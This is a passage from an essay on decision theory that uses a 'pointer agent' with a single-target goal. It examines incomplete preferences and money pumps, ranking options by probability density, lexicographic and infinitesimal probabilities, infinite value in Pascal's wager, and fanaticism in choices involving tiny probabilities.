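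### Whether avoiding waste requires a utility function

The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a different objection in 2023. He argued that none of the theorems cited by writers on AI safety shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk following a dominated strategy, a claim those writers had often made. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects axioms to a utility function and doesn't involve dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

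Completeness is the assumption most open to challenge. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If it still has no preference, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

A trader might try to exploit the gap in the agent's preferences. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone, which leaves it a dollar worse off. Yudkowsky replied to Thornley that an agent with no preference between two things has no reason to object to such swaps, so a trader can arrange them in whichever direction completes the money pump.

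But nothing in the agent's preferences forces it to accept both swaps. Thornley suggests that it follow a rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it would keep the album. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades, the rule never requires it to act against its preferences. So the agent can object to losing a dollar without ranking eggs against albums.

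In *Why not subagents*, the more developed answer to Thornley, Wentworth and David Lorell argue that incomplete preferences do lead to a dominated strategy, reversing Wentworth's earlier view. Two people share a pizza and each can veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy and the other any move from anchovy to pepperoni. If those are the only trades on offer, they are stuck with mushroom. They could instead agree in advance to give up each veto with some probability, chosen so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. This turns some mushroom pizzas into pepperoni ones, which both prefer, and also moves the pair towards complete preferences.

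That argument relies on the pair judging each trade without looking ahead to the next. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formally proves, for choices under both certainty and uncertainty, that an agent can keep its preference gaps and still avoid dominated strategies if it compares whole plans and rejects any that are strictly worse than an earlier alternative. Wentworth and Lorell's argument may still apply when a far-sighted designer builds a short-sighted agent, but the general claim that avoiding waste requires complete preferences seems to fail. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out that incomplete preferences are everywhere in ordinary life and argue that decision theory should be revised to cover them.

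None of this is a problem for the pointer agent, because its preferences are complete. An agent with two targets and no view about which matters more could have a gap in its preferences without necessarily wasting anything.

### A practical test

To guard against Shah's construction, a reader can state the target of a single-outcome goal before seeing the behaviour, describe it in terms of future states, and name an action that the goal forbids. "The pointer is at x\* at noon" meets all three conditions. It forbids replacing a peg fixed at x\* with the worn motor, which sometimes misses. "Whatever the twitching motor turns out to do" fails, because nobody can state the target until the motor has finished and no action could violate the goal.

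The requirement about future states is the most open to exceptions. Someone may care how the pointer gets to x\*, for example that it never touches the right end on the way. This goal is about the path, but it still rules out some behaviour if the person states it in advance. The description must pick out a few features of the path rather than copy the agent's whole record.

Whether a goal rules out any behaviour also depends on the available options. If the agent can choose only between two motors, and neither has any chance of an exact hit, the all-or-nothing goal rules out neither choice.

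## Ranking options when each has probability zero of hitting the target

An all-or-nothing agent is indifferent among motors that scatter the pointer smoothly along the rail, because each has probability zero of an exact hit. The agent is even indifferent between using the best of these motors and leaving the pointer at the left end, where it can't hit the target. The axioms allow this, but a person with such a goal will usually feel that some motors are better than others.

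Suppose we have two motors and measure positions in centimetres from x\*, so the target is 0. Each motor's stopping positions follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for motor A, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2 for motor B. A's stops are centred on the target but widely scattered, while B's are tightly clustered but centred half a centimetre too far to the right.

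### Allowing a tolerance

The simplest way to distinguish between the motors is to count any stop within ε of the target as a hit. The table gives each motor's chance of a hit, and that chance divided by 2ε, the width of the interval around the target.

| Tolerance ε (cm) | Chance of a hit, A | Chance of a hit, B | A's chance ÷ 2ε | B's chance ÷ 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.683 | 0.994 | 0.341 | 0.497 |
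| 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.021 | 0.398 | 0.107 |
| 0.01 | 0.0080 | 0.0018 | 0.399 | 0.088 |

At a tolerance of one centimetre, motor B is much better, because almost all of its stops fall between 0 and 1. At a tolerance of one millimetre, A is nearly four times as likely to hit, because B rarely stops that close to the target. The two are equally good at a tolerance of about 0.4 centimetres.

If the agent has a practical reason for a tolerance, such as a slot the pointer must fit into, the tolerance is part of the goal and determines which motor to choose. A tolerance that only stands in for exactness is harder to justify, because the ranking can depend on its size. All tolerances below 0.4 centimetres rank A and B the same way, but that threshold is different for other pairs of motors. Suppose a third motor aims 0.06 centimetres too far to the right, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Its chance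 of landing within 0.1 centimetres of the target is 97.7 per cent, compared with 8.0 per cent for A. At a tolerance of 0.01 centimetres, its chance is 0.60 per cent and A's is 0.80 per cent, so A ranks higher. However small a tolerance the agent picks, a smaller one would reverse the ranking of some pair of motors.

A tolerance that is too wide can even favour a motor that never comes close to the target. *An order-theoretic perspective on modes and maximum a posteriori estimation* (Lambley and Sullivan, 2022) describes a distribution with two humps, centred at −1 and +1, each extending half a unit either way, so no stop ever lands at the midpoint, 0. At a tolerance of 1, no target position is hit more often than the midpoint. At a tolerance of 1.5, the midpoint is the best position, because every stop counts as a hit, whereas a target at the centre of either hump would be hit only half the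 time. An agent that used a tolerance of 1.5 and could slide such a motor along the rail would therefore centre it on x\*, and every stop would be at least half a unit away from x\*.

### Letting the tolerance shrink

The last two columns of the table suggest a way to avoid choosing a tolerance. Dividing both chances by the same width doesn't change which is larger, but it keeps them from both going to zero as ε shrinks. A's result approaches 0.399 and B's approaches 0.088. These limits are the motors' probability densities at the target, and ranking by density puts A first.

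In symbols, if a motor's stops have density f, and f is continuous at x\*, its value is

V(f) = lim (1/2ε) × (probability of a stop within ε of x\*) = f(x\*), as ε → 0.

This is the Dirac delta form of the goal. The delta takes a whole density and returns its height at one point. It doesn't assign a number to a single stop, which also makes it awkward as a reward for a learning agent.

If the agent uses A with probability t and B otherwise, the density at the target is the weighted average 0.399t + 0.088(1 − t). The earlier check of the axioms relied only on hit chances averaging in this way, so it also applies to densities. The density ranking therefore satisfies all four axioms as long as every option has a density that is continuous at x\*.

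Even so, no utility function on positions produces this ranking. Suppose some function u did.

1. Consider motors that always stop the pointer within some narrow stretch away from x\*. They all have density zero at the target, so the agent is indifferent among them.
2. The average of u must therefore be the same over every such stretch, which makes u constant along the rail, except perhaps on a set of points with total length zero.
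3. A smooth lottery gives that exceptional set probability zero, even if it includes x\* and u(x\*) is enormous. So every smooth lottery has the same expected utility, and the agent is indifferent between A and B after all.

Ranking smooth lotteries by their probability density at the target is consistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The theorem derives the utility of an outcome from how the agent ranks getting that outcome for certain, but a smooth lottery gives every single outcome probability zero. When all the lotteries are smooth, the axioms still guarantee that the ranking can be represented by a number for each lottery, with the number for a mixture equal to the weighted average of the numbers for its components. However, a lottery's number need not be an average of the utilities of its outcomes. An agent that ranks by density is therefore coherent in the sense that it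 satisfies the four axioms, but it isn't an expected utility maximiser in the usual sense.

The original all-or-nothing agent was indifferent between A and B, and its goal did not require it to care about density. Adopting the density ranking adds the judgement that, between two motors that will almost certainly miss the target, the better one is the one that more often comes very close to it.

### Changing the units

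A density is probability per unit of length, so it changes with the units. In millimetres, A's density at the target is 0.0399 and B's is 0.0088. Both have fallen by a factor of ten, and A's is still higher.

The same holds for less uniform changes. Suppose a dial shows the square of the pointer's distance from the left end, so that the target of 40 centimetres reads 1,600. Near the target, a small movement of the pointer changes the reading by about 80 times as much, since the slope of x² at 40 is 80. Both motors' densities there are therefore 1/80 as large on the dial as on the rail. Any smooth rescaling divides all the motors' densities at x\* by the same factor, the slope of the new scale at that point, so their order stays the same as long as the slope isn't zero.

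With two targets, the ranking can differ between the rail and the dial because the slope can differ between the targets. Suppose the agent would be equally happy with a stop at exactly 40 centimetres or exactly 10, and ranks motors by the sum of their densities at those two points. One motor has a density of 0.3 per centimetre at 40 and none at 10, while another has 0.2 at 10 and none at 40. The first motor ranks higher on the rail. On the dial, the slope is 80 at the first target and 20 at the second. Dividing by these slopes gives densities of 0.00375 for the first motor and 0.01 for the second, so the second motor ranks higher.

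So a density agent that treats both targets as equally important must also specify the scale on which they are equal. For example, it could value a stop within a tenth of a millimetre of one target as much as a stop within a tenth of a millimetre of the other. To keep the same preferences on the dial, it would then weight the targets four to one. An all-or-nothing agent with two targets doesn't have this problem, because the probability of an exact hit is the same in any units.

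### Adding an option that can hit exactly

So far every option has been smooth. Suppose the agent can also buy a latch that catches the pointer at x\* one time in a million and otherwise sends it to the left end. Its chance of a hit is one in a million however small the tolerance ε, so dividing that chance by 2ε gives a number that grows without limit as ε shrinks. The latch therefore beats A, and it would also beat a motor a thousand times better than A. In general, an option with an atom at x\*, meaning any positive probability of landing exactly there, beats every smooth option.

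This violates mixture continuity. Since the latch is better than A and A is better than B, continuity requires some mixture of the latch and B to be exactly as good as A. But any mixture that gives the latch positive probability has an atom at x\* and is therefore better than A, and the only remaining option is B itself, which is worse than A.

The agent can still have an orderly ranking. It compares the chances of an exact hit first and uses density only to break ties, much as a dictionary compares second letters only when the first ones match. This ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies independence, because mixing in a third option changes both comparisons in the same way. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, survey versions of expected utility theory that weaken the continuity axiom to allow such rankings. (An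 agent that gives x\* infinite utility also loses mixture continuity, for a different reason.)

An agent can prefer the latch and still satisfy mixture continuity, although the preference may look fanatical because A is better at any tolerance above about 12.5 nanometres. The original all-or-nothing agent prefers the latch, and it satisfies the axiom because it is indifferent between A and B. The axiom fails only when the agent also cares about density. To keep the axiom, the agent can give up the tie-break or settle on a fixed tolerance. I think the fixed tolerance is usually better for a real pointer, because a person who prefers the latch to A must care about distances far too small for most instruments to detect.

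### When shrinking the tolerance gives no clear answer

For some pairs of motors, the ranking never settles as the tolerance shrinks. Lambley and Sullivan compare the probability of two points under a single distribution, but we can turn their examples into pairs of motors by shifting the distribution to put each point in turn at x\*. In one example, both densities are infinite at the target, and each motor's chance of stopping within ε of it oscillates around a curve proportional to the square root of ε. With one choice of the example's parameter, the lead switches between the motors each time the tolerance halves, and it is never more than about 6 per cent. We can rank the two motors at any fixed tolerance, but in the limit neither is better and they are not equally good.

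The agent could fill such gaps arbitrarily. Lambley and Sullivan point out that an incomplete ranking can always be extended to a complete one, but here there are three ways to extend it, with either point ahead or the two tied. *Classification of small-ball modes and maximum a posteriori estimators in metric spaces* (2023) sorts the possible definitions of a most probable point into several non-equivalent groups. Some require a point to rank first along every sequence of shrinking tolerances, and others along only one. In the wobbling example, neither motor ranks first along every sequence, but each does along some. An agent can avoid the problem by considering only motors whose densities are finite and continuous at x\*, as those of ordinary motors presumably are.

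A different problem arises when the agent has infinitely many options. Statisticians often estimate an unknown quantity by the value at which its probability density is highest. Suppose you instead choose the guess most likely to fall within ε of the truth, and let ε shrink. *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators* (Bassett and Deride, 2018) shows that your guesses don't always approach the peak of the density, although textbooks justify the estimate by saying they do.

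In the pointer version of their counterexample, the rail is endless and the motor's pattern of scatter is fixed, but the agent can slide the motor to choose which part of the pattern lies over x\*. The scatter's density has a sharp peak of height 1 at 0 and falls steeply on both sides. Near each positive whole number n, it has a flat-topped bump of height 1 − 1/2ⁿ and width about 1/2ⁿ. The bumps get narrower and taller as n increases but never reach height 1, so 0 is the only highest point.

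At a tolerance of 1/8, the chance of a hit is 0.167 with the peak over x\* and at least 0.176 with the middle of the second bump there. The second bump does better because it is about as wide as the interval that counts as a hit and stays high across nearly all of it. At a tolerance of 1/32, the chance is 0.052 with the peak over x\* and at least 0.058 with the fourth bump there. As the tolerance shrinks further, the best bump to place over x\* is farther and farther from the peak, and the peak is never the best choice again.

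Bassett and Deride prove that the textbook claim holds if, for some height, the region where the density exceeds that height is bounded and contains an interval. The best positions then have at least one limit point, and every limit point is a highest point of the density. Their counterexample fails this condition because infinitely many bumps rise above any height below 1, and no part of the density rises above 1. The condition holds for a density with a single peak and for any reasonably regular density confined to a bounded stretch, which covers a motor on a metre-long rail.

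Even in the counterexample, choosing the peak reduces the hit chance only slightly. The hit chance at the peak, divided by the width of the stretch, is 0.667 at the first tolerance and 0.833 at the second, and it approaches 1, the most any position could achieve. Bassett and Deride prove more generally that, for finite densities, the peak is always a limit of nearly best positions. None of this affects the choice between A and B, because for two fixed motors with different continuous densities at x\*, the one with the higher density is more likely to hit the target at every small enough tolerance.

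### Ranking events of probability zero

Another approach keeps the all-or-nothing utility function but refines the probabilities. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) replaces the agent's single probability distribution with an ordered list of them. The agent compares options by their expected utility under the first distribution, turns to the second only if the options tie, and so on down the list.

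Blume and colleagues give the example of a die that might land on a face or an edge. The first distribution gives each of the six faces probability 1/6, and the second gives each of the twelve edges probability 1/12. One bet pays v dollars if the die lands on face 1, and another pays one dollar if it lands on face 2 or on any edge. The agent prefers the first bet if v is above 1 and the second if v is below 1. When v equals 1, the bets tie under the first distribution, and the second distribution breaks the tie in favour of the second bet. No value of v makes the agent indifferent, so mixture continuity fails. Blume and colleagues prove that preferences have this form exactly when they satisfy the other usual axioms and a weaker continuity axiom, which applies only to options that differ in a single state of the world.

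A corner has probability zero under both distributions, so this agent ignores it. Adding a third distribution over the eight corners makes the agent take them into account. Once every state has positive probability under at least one distribution on the list, the agent always prefers an option that is better than the alternative in some state and worse in none. An ordinary expected utility maximiser can be indifferent between the two if the states where they differ have probability zero.

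For the two motors, a state describes what each would do if the agent ran it. The first distribution gives probability 1 to both motors missing. The second covers the cases where exactly one hits, and under it the probability that A hits is about 0.82 and that B hits is about 0.18, in proportion to their densities of 0.399 and 0.088. A third distribution covers the case where both hit. The motors tie at zero under the first distribution, so the agent compares them under the second and prefers A.

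However, the figures 0.82 and 0.18 come from the densities, not from the theorem. The theorem derives the list from an agent's preferences, so it gives an indifferent agent no reason to prefer either motor. It also covers only finitely many states, which is enough for two motors that either hit or miss, but not for every position on the rail.

Blume and colleagues show that infinitesimal probabilities can replace the list. In the pointer case, each motor's hit probability is 2δ times its density at the target, where δ is an infinitesimal length. Motor A then has the higher expected utility, and a latch with any non-infinitesimal chance of a hit still beats both motors. The agent can add, multiply and divide these probabilities in the usual way, which is simpler than keeping a list.

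### Whether possible events can have probability zero

Lewis and Skyrms wanted infinitesimals for a different reason. They wanted to preserve regularity, the rule that only the impossible has probability zero. Skyrms supported the rule with a betting argument. If an agent assigns probability zero to an exact hit, it should regard zero as a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar on a hit. But if it sells the bet for nothing, it might lose a dollar and can't gain anything.

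Easwaran replies that expected value determines whether to sell only when the price differs from the expected value. When the two are equal, a non-numerical reason can break the tie, such as the fact that the agent can only lose by selling. The agent can then refuse to sell without assigning a positive probability to a hit.

Hájek also rejects regularity in *Staying Regular?*, but draws a more radical conclusion for decision theory. Suppose someone can choose between nothing and a gamble that pays a million dollars if a dart lands exactly on the point 1/2. Expected utility theory rates the options equally, but the gamble is better if the dart lands on 1/2 and no worse otherwise. Hájek holds that the gamble is the better option and that expected utility theory, on its usual interpretation, is wrong about the case. Pruss (2022) outlines the opposite response, accepting that indifference is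 sometimes rational even when one option is sure to turn out better. Pruss compares this to assigning a price of zero to a dart game that pays a dollar only for hitting the exact centre.

The pointer agent faces Hájek's choice whenever it compares motor A with leaving the pointer at the left end. Hájek's verdict seems right for someone who wants the pointer at x\*, since running A has no downside and might work. But this tie-break only favors options that could hit x\* over options that can't. Both A and B could, so it doesn't help the agent choose between them.

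Easwaran discusses two ways to compare events of probability zero. The first counts an event as more likely than another if it includes every outcome in the other and at least one more. This can't rank the motors, because a hit by A neither includes nor excludes a hit by B. The second compares how probable each event is given that one of them happens. It favours A by 0.82 to 0.18 if we calculate these probabilities by shrinking the same interval around x\* for both motors. The usual formula for conditional probability can't give these figures, because it would divide by zero. Both Easwaran and Hájek therefore favour theories that take conditional probability as basic. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, accepts that such proposals rank possible events above impossible ones, but offers a counterexample to all of them as general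 ways of ordering events.

Hájek's main objection to infinitesimals is that they start an arms race. If a defender of regularity adds infinitesimal probabilities, an opponent can imagine a dart thrown at a line that itself contains infinitesimal distances. Each point lies inside intervals of every infinitesimal width, so its probability is smaller than every infinitesimal and must be zero. Hájek cites a proof by Pruss that regularity fails whenever there are more outcomes than available probability values. Hofweber (2018) replies that such arguments rest on a misunderstanding of the role of numbers in measuring probability, and that for any given set of events, some system of infinitesimals is rich enough. Hájek objects that standard probability theory fixes its numbers before anyone chooses the events.

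This dispute matters little for the pointer, because there are enough ordinary infinitesimals to give every point on the rail a positive probability. Easwaran's objection is more relevant. Proving that these infinitesimals exist requires a form of the axiom of choice, which doesn't provide a specific example. If physical quantities are ordinary real numbers, and an agent's beliefs depend on physical facts in any way that standard set theory without that axiom can describe, then no fact about the agent could determine which infinitesimal it assigns to a hit. Easwaran accepts infinitesimals as a tool for calculation and finds that lists of ordinary probability distributions avoid the objection.

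Regularity also wouldn't determine which motor to choose. It requires A and B to have positive probabilities of hitting the target, but it doesn't require A's to be larger. An agent could assign B the larger infinitesimal and still satisfy regularity, so the agent still needs a reason to choose by density.

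## Giving one outcome infinite or enormous value

An all-or-nothing agent never has to weigh a hit against anything else. But suppose the pointer agent also values money, at 1 unit of utility per dollar. It then has to decide how much to pay for a better chance of x\*. Ordinary expected utility theory gives an answer if a hit has a finite value, however large, but the theory has to be modified if a hit is worth infinitely more than money. Problems can also arise when every outcome has a finite value, if for every prize there is another worth far more.

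### A large finite value

If a hit has utility 10¹² and each dollar has utility 1, a latch that works one time in a billion has expected utility 10¹² × 10⁻⁹ = 1,000, so the agent will pay up to $1,000 for it. These preferences satisfy all four axioms because they come from a utility function whose values are finite real numbers. Mixture continuity holds because the latch is a mixture of a certain hit and nothing, and the agent is indifferent between that mixture and $1,000.

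The agent would buy a million of these latches at $999 each, spending almost a billion dollars for about one chance in a thousand of ever hitting x\*. This may still look reckless, but it is a mistake only if 10¹² is the wrong exchange rate between hits and dollars. Someone who finds the purchase absurd has learned that they value a hit less than they thought.

A finite value also limits what the agent will pay. If the outcome is worth $10¹², a latch that works one time in a trillion is worth only $1 to the agent. A motor that scatters the pointer smoothly is worth nothing, since its probability of producing the outcome is zero and 10¹² × 0 = 0. If the agent has only such motors and they cost anything to run, it leaves the pointer where it is.

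### Infinite value and Pascal's wager

In arithmetic extended to include infinity, infinity times any positive number is infinity, and adding or subtracting a finite amount leaves it infinite. So if a hit is worth infinity, a latch that works with probability 0.9 and one that works with probability 0.1 both have infinite expected utility. The agent is indifferent between them, even if the worse latch costs a million dollars more.

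Mixture continuity fails as well. A hit is better than $10, and $10 is better than nothing, so continuity requires some mixture of a hit and nothing to be exactly as good as $10. But any mixture with a positive chance of a hit is worth infinity, and the only other option is nothing for certain, which is worse than $10. A preference is called non-Archimedean when, as here, any positive chance of one thing outweighs every amount of another.

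The strict form of independence also fails. The agent prefers a certain hit to nothing. If we mix each of these half and half with a certain hit, the first becomes a certain hit and the second becomes a 50 per cent chance of a hit. Both have infinite expected utility, so the agent is indifferent between them, although strict independence requires it to prefer the first.

The best-known argument that uses infinite value is Pascal's wager, from the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal. *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek, 2003) gives a modern version. To wager for God is to adopt a way of life that fosters belief. If God exists, this brings an infinite reward. Every other outcome has finite utility. Wagering for God therefore has infinite expected utility as long as the probability that God exists is positive, while wagering against God has finite expected utility.

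Hájek argues that the conclusion doesn't follow, developing points by Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff. Someone could toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so this has the same expected utility as wagering outright. The same is true of wagering only if a die lands on six or a lottery ticket wins. Even going for a beer has infinite expected utility, because the drinker might still end up wagering for God. Every action therefore ties for best, so comparing expected utilities gives no reason to choose one over another.

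Hájek argues that running the argument again after the coin lands tails gives a person no more reason to wager for God than before, because their expected utility is still infinite whatever they do next. The pointer agent has the same problem. If it leaves the latch in its box, there is still some chance that somebody will install it later, so doing nothing is worth as much as installing it now.

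The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed breaking ties by choosing the option with the best chance of the prize. This gives the right answer for the latches, but it adds a principle to expected utility maximisation. It also doesn't settle what to do if there are several infinite prizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* suggest that a supreme pleasure machine could be another source of infinite utility. An agent with access to such a machine would be indifferent between using it and going for x\*. And if some outcome were infinitely bad, an option that risked it for a chance of x\* would have expected utility ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

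### Two ways to repair infinite value

One repair is to rank options by their chance of a hit, comparing the expected amount of money only when the chances are equal. This is lexicographic utility, which Melvin Hausner and Robert Thrall developed in 1954. Hájek applies it to the wager by separating "heavenly" from "earthly" value, so that any gain in heavenly value outweighs any loss in earthly value.

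Another repair replaces infinity with infinite numbers that obey ordinary arithmetic. Both the hyperreal numbers and the surreal numbers include these, and Hájek prefers the surreals. The mathematician John Conway built the surreals in stages, placing each new number between two sets of earlier ones. The number ω is the first that is larger than every whole number. Unlike ∞, it changes when we add to it or divide it, so ω/2 is smaller than ω and ω + 1 is larger.

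The table compares a latch that works with probability 0.9 with one that works with probability 0.1 and comes with $1,000.

| Value of a hit | Chance of 0.9 | Chance of 0.1 plus $1,000 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 1,100 | 0.1 plus $1,000 |
| 10¹² | 900 billion | 100 billion + 1,000 | 0.9 |
| ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | Indifferent |
| Lexicographic | (0.9, 0) | (0.1, 1,000) | 0.9 |
| ω | 0.9ω | 0.1ω + 1,000 | 0.9 |

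Under both repairs, the agent chooses the better latch. The repairs always lead to the same choice when probabilities are ordinary real numbers and money is finite, because any real difference in the chance of a hit, multiplied by ω, exceeds every finite sum of money. They can lead to different choices if the agent allows infinitesimal probabilities. A 1/ω chance at a prize worth ω has an expected value of 1, so an agent that values the prize at ω would prefer $2, but a lexicographic agent would still take the chance.

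Both repairs restore strict independence, since a mixture with a higher chance of a hit now counts as better. They still violate mixture continuity, because any real chance of a hit beats $10.

Hájek thinks that these repairs conflict with Pascal's view that salvation is the best possible thing and that adding to infinity changes nothing. A reward of ω is worse than ω + 1 and vastly worse than ω². With lexicographic utility, one can imagine a third kind of value that outweighs the heavenly kind. But if adding to a reward can't increase its value, halving its probability doesn't seem to reduce its expected value either. The pointer agent can accept the repairs without this problem, because it only needs x\* to outweigh money, not to be the best possible thing.

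Non-Archimedean preferences can satisfy Countable Independence, which extends independence to infinite mixtures. Russell and Isaacs give the example of Maggie, who can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay home. She compares options by the chance of the aquarium and uses the chance of the park only to break ties. Russell (2020) proves in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* that complete and transitive preferences satisfy Countable Independence exactly when lists of bounded real numbers, compared lexicographically, can represent them. The lists can be infinitely long.

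This result places two limits on the pointer agent. The utility of money must be bounded, even though money only breaks ties, so an agent that values every extra dollar equally fails the condition. There also can't be an endless series of prizes, each infinitely better than the last, because a gamble with some chance of every prize in the series would be better than any prize it could yield.

In practice, a finite value for a hit can often produce the same choices as the lexicographic ranking. If the agent's options never differ by more than $1,000, and their chances of a hit are either equal or differ by at least one in a billion, any value above 10¹² is enough. Hájek suggests a similar version of the wager, in which salvation has a finite value large enough to persuade even the most sceptical person who gives God's existence a positive, non-infinitesimal probability.

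### When only the chance of the prize matters

When two options differ in their chance of a hit, a lexicographic agent always picks the one with the higher chance. It would pay its last dollar to raise that chance from 0.9 to 0.9000001. Money affects its choice only when the chances are exactly equal, which may almost never happen in a complicated world. Even a decision about lunch can affect the chance of a hit, because money saved today could pay for repairs to the latch tomorrow.

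But if every option gives the pointer a smooth probability distribution over where it stops, each has zero chance of landing it exactly on the target. The agent then chooses by money alone, unless it first ranks the options by their probability density at the target.

Binary consequentialism is an informal proposal for a similar all-or-nothing rule, derived from broader moral goals. It divides possible futures into one good outcome and one bad outcome, and ranks actions by how much they raise the probability of the good one. Supporters argue that people who care about many things should end up acting this way. If the rule were instead a basic moral view, it would seem absurd, since it would allow someone to care only about who wins next year's Super Bowl.

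One of their arguments is that infinitely good futures outweigh all finite ones, and that people today can affect only whether such a future happens, not how good it is. This is lexicographic reasoning, so it needs one of the repairs above to avoid Hájek's ties. It also needs a third category if the future could be infinitely bad.

The other argument uses only finite values. Its supporters think a future will capture even 0.1 per cent of the available value only if some civilisation works out what is best and then pursues it. They also think we can affect whether this happens, but not whether the civilisation then achieves 0.1, 4 or 99 per cent of what is possible. This last claim is empirical, and it matters a lot because, if good futures would otherwise achieve 4 per cent, raising that to 5 per cent is worth as much as making a good future 25 per cent more likely. The binary rule is at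 best an approximation here, because the underlying values still distinguish between good futures.

### Prizes that keep growing

A different problem arises when every prize is finite but there is no limit to how valuable a prize can be. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance of getting it by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 swaps the prize is 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance of getting it is below 10⁻²¹.

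Each swap seems like an improvement, but the last ticket seems much worse than the first. If every swap is an improvement and preferences are transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if, for any sure thing and any tiny probability, it prefers that probability of some large enough prize to the sure thing. They call it timid if it sometimes refuses a slight drop in probability no matter how much the prize grows. Every theory must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. An expected utility maximiser is reckless if the utility of these prizes is unbounded and timid if it is bounded.

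The pointer agent doesn't face this choice if a hit is the only prize and has a fixed value. The devil can't offer it a better hit, so it has no reason to accept a lower chance. The paradox applies to it only if it also wants something that can grow without limit, such as money.

Unbounded utility causes problems even when every outcome has finite value. Russell and Isaacs describe Lin, who values each dollar equally and owns a ticket for the St. Petersburg gamble. Its expected payout is infinite, so the ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum. But it always pays a finite sum, so a guaranteed prize worth more than every finite sum would be better than the ticket. No guaranteed prize is therefore worth exactly as much as the ticket, even if values can be hyperreal or surreal numbers.

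Suppose a stranger offers Lin another St. Petersburg ticket and $100 in exchange for hers. She pays $50 for a ride to make the swap. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she refuses the swap and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused whatever the other ticket had paid, so her strategy is dominated by staying at home, which would have left her with the same ticket and $50 more.

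Russell and Isaacs think the case against preferences like Lin's is about as strong as the usual case for expected utility theory, but they are not sure what to conclude. They quote an example about Methuselah, who would give up a dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if it added enough years. His preferences seem reasonable, but they lead to the same problem as Lin's.

Recklessness about finite prizes also leads to an obsession with infinite ones. Beckstead and Thomas derive this in three steps.

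1. A reckless agent prefers some finite prize with a tiny probability p to a given sure thing.
2. An infinite prize with probability p is at least as good as that finite prize with probability p.
3. By transitivity, the agent prefers the infinite prize with probability p to the sure thing.

This holds for any positive p and any finite sure thing. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future society that could build an extremely good but finite utopia. If its members were obsessed with infinite value, they would probably spend nearly everything searching for a way to create it, and they would continue until they were certain the search was hopeless. In ordinary life the obsession might change people's reasons more than their actions. The main reason to avoid smoking, for example, might be to live long enough for someone to discover a source of infinite value.

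### Whether to accept tiny chances of enormous value

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that we should accept such gambles when moral value is at stake. Fanaticism in this sense is close to what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. In Wilkinson's example, a fanatic spends $2,000 on research with a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future, rather than on bednets that would certainly save one person from malaria.

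Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson doubts that intuitions about tiny probabilities are reliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once and make too few decisions for long shots to pay off. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the decisions of a great many people, so the gambles may pay off across all those decisions.

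Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it. Suppose a sure value of v is at least as good as a one-in-a-billion chance of any prize, however large. If some smaller sure value is worse than such a gamble, we can multiply all the values in both options by the same number until the smaller value reaches v. The gamble is then no longer better, even though the values have kept the same proportions. If no smaller sure value is worse, there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no prize at the lower probability is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one. Neither result seems acceptable for moral value. But the argument doesn't apply to the pointer agent's interest in x\*, because one hit can't be twice as good as another.

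The most common way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on utility, which the theorem linking weak continuity to bounded utility also requires. But this limit can lead to extreme caution once things are going well. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that ten billion years of happy life would bring someone very close to the limit. This person could then prefer a coin toss between ten billion happy years and an hour of misery to a coin toss between 10⁸⁰ happy years and an hour and one second of misery. Avoiding the extra second of misery would matter more to them than gaining the additional happy years.

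A limit on the total value of the world also makes choices depend on things they can't affect. If there are already enough good lives in distant galaxies, creating more here adds almost nothing. Wilkinson points out that events in ancient Egypt could matter in the same way. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) shows that this objection helps fanatics less than it appears to, because fanaticism is also inconsistent with the general principle that unaffected events never matter. A fanatic needs a more restricted version of the principle.

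Another way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold. This fails for the even spin along the rail, where every stopping point has probability zero, so the agent would have to ignore them all. Even with a few discrete outcomes, what the agent ignores depends on how finely we describe them. Ten more years of happy life may be likely, but if we describe those years as exact sequences of events, each sequence could fall below the threshold.

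Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version, which ranks an option's possible results from worst to best and uses the extremes only to break ties. It handles the even spin but still has a sharp threshold. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

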